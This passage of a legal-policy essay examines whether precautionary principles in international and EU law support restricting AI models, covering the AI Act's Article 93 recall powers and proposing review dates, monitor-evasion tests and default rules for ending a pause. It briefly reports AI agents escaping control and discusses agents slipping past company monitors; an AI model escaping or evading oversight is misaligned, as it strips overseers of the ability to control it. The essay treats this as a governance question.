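Several of these steps can be challenged, largely with material from the article's own notes. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some scholars think it still applies only to the environment. When the UN Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life, it was discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

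Duties to protect people from foreseeable threats are also hard to extend to AI. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states had a duty to protect people from dangerous activities before anyone died, but its cases concerned familiar dangers, such as those of a waste site and a reservoir. In a case about islanders threatened by rising seas within 10 to 15 years, the Human Rights Committee considered the threat but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life.

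International law gives little support to reversing the burden of proof. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that precaution might help interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden. Human rights law binds states, not companies, so a government would have to impose the burden on developers through its own legislation.

Even if every step of the argument succeeded, it would not require a pause. States have considerable freedom in how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. A government that licensed developers and required them to report incidents could claim to have met its duty.

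The law is clearer about what states may do. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on scientific opinion that is "divergent, but qualified and respected". A country that restricted foreign AI models could use this argument in a trade dispute without having to show that most experts expected a catastrophe. Even Sunstein accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

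### European review duties and the AI Act

Courts in the European Union treat precaution as a general principle that covers health and consumer safety as well as the environment. The Commission's 2000 communication called for precautionary measures to be reviewed, and the Union's 2002 food law made those reviews mandatory for food. Under that law, officials may adopt provisional measures if there may be a danger to health but the science is uncertain, and they must review the measures within a reasonable time.

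The communication lets officials maintain a provisional measure for as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, so a provisional measure can last a long time. A review doesn't guarantee that a restriction will end, but it does oblige officials to look at the evidence again and give reasons that a court can examine.

The European Commission has had direct powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The legal tests differ from step to step. The first row of the table comes from the Act's recitals, as reproduced by Springlex, and the other rows come from the European Commission's *Article 93*.

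| Step | Legal test |
|---|---|
| A panel of scientists alerts the Commission's AI Office | Reason to suspect "a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level" |
| The Commission asks the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
| The Commission asks the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |

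Article 93 of the EU AI Act requires serious and substantiated concern for measures that reduce a risk but, oddly, not for a recall, which is the most drastic step. A company that challenged a recall would probably argue that it was disproportionate, because European law requires official measures to be proportionate in any case. A court would then have to weigh the danger against the burden of the recall, and the Act contains little guidance on how to do that.

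After this summer's escapes by AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its first use of the new powers was much milder, with the AI Office sending formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. The Commission is also building its own test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

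This arrangement separates the two parts of the burden of proof. Providers must produce the evidence, but they may keep selling a model until the Commission decides that a restriction is necessary. That is sensible for models whose failures we could correct, but less adequate for a model that might escape control, because the damage could be done before the Commission finished its evaluation. A recall also applies only to the European market and wouldn't stop an American company from training a model or using it internally in the United States.

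Article 93 does not set a date for reviewing a restriction or conditions for ending it. If the Commission ever uses this power as a precaution, it should include both in its decision.

### The parts of an exit rule

Suppose a government bars a company from using a new model to build its successor, because the model's agents might escape supervision. A workable rule for ending the restriction would have four parts.

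Six months might be a reasonable time to wait before reviewing a restriction. The review date has to leave enough time for research but come soon enough that the results still apply to the models developers are using.

The government could have independent teams try to get the agents past the company's monitors, and state in advance what detection rate would be high enough to lift the restriction. The company would have to provide access to the model. If the government can't name any result that would lead it to lift the restriction, the restriction is a ban, and calling it provisional is misleading.

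A named official or agency with access to the evidence should decide whether to end a restriction, rather than the company, which would profit from ending it. A legislature or court should be able to overrule that decision, since an agency set up to run a restriction may also be slow to give it up.

Reviews often end in deadlock, and then the default applies. Suppose five governments control an international pause and decide independently. In the table, each has an 80% chance of favoring one side.

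| Rule | Chance that the pause ends if each government probably wants to end it | Chance that it ends if each probably wants to continue |
|---|---|---|
| It continues unless all five vote to end it | 33% | 0.03% |
| It ends unless all five vote to extend it | 99.97% | 67% |

If governments must agree unanimously to end the pause, it will probably continue even when most of them want to end it, which is the permanent ban Bostrom describes. A pause that needs unanimous renewal will probably end even when most of them think it is still necessary. A majority vote would avoid both results, but powerful states may refuse to be bound by one.

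Whether a restriction expires or renews by default should depend on which mistake would be worse. It makes sense to let a restriction lapse if it guards against an expensive but recoverable harm, such as a cyberattack on a company. If the possible harm is extinction, automatic expiry is hard to defend, because diplomats' failure to agree on an extension is not evidence that a model has become safe. But automatic renewal allows the procrastination that Bostrom fears.

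As a compromise, the restriction could weaken in stages. If nobody decides at the six-month review, the company might be allowed to use the model to work on its successor, under outside supervision and with a limit on computing power. Each later stage would begin only if the previous one had passed without a serious incident. The government could stop the process at any stage, but it would have to publish its evidence and set a new date.
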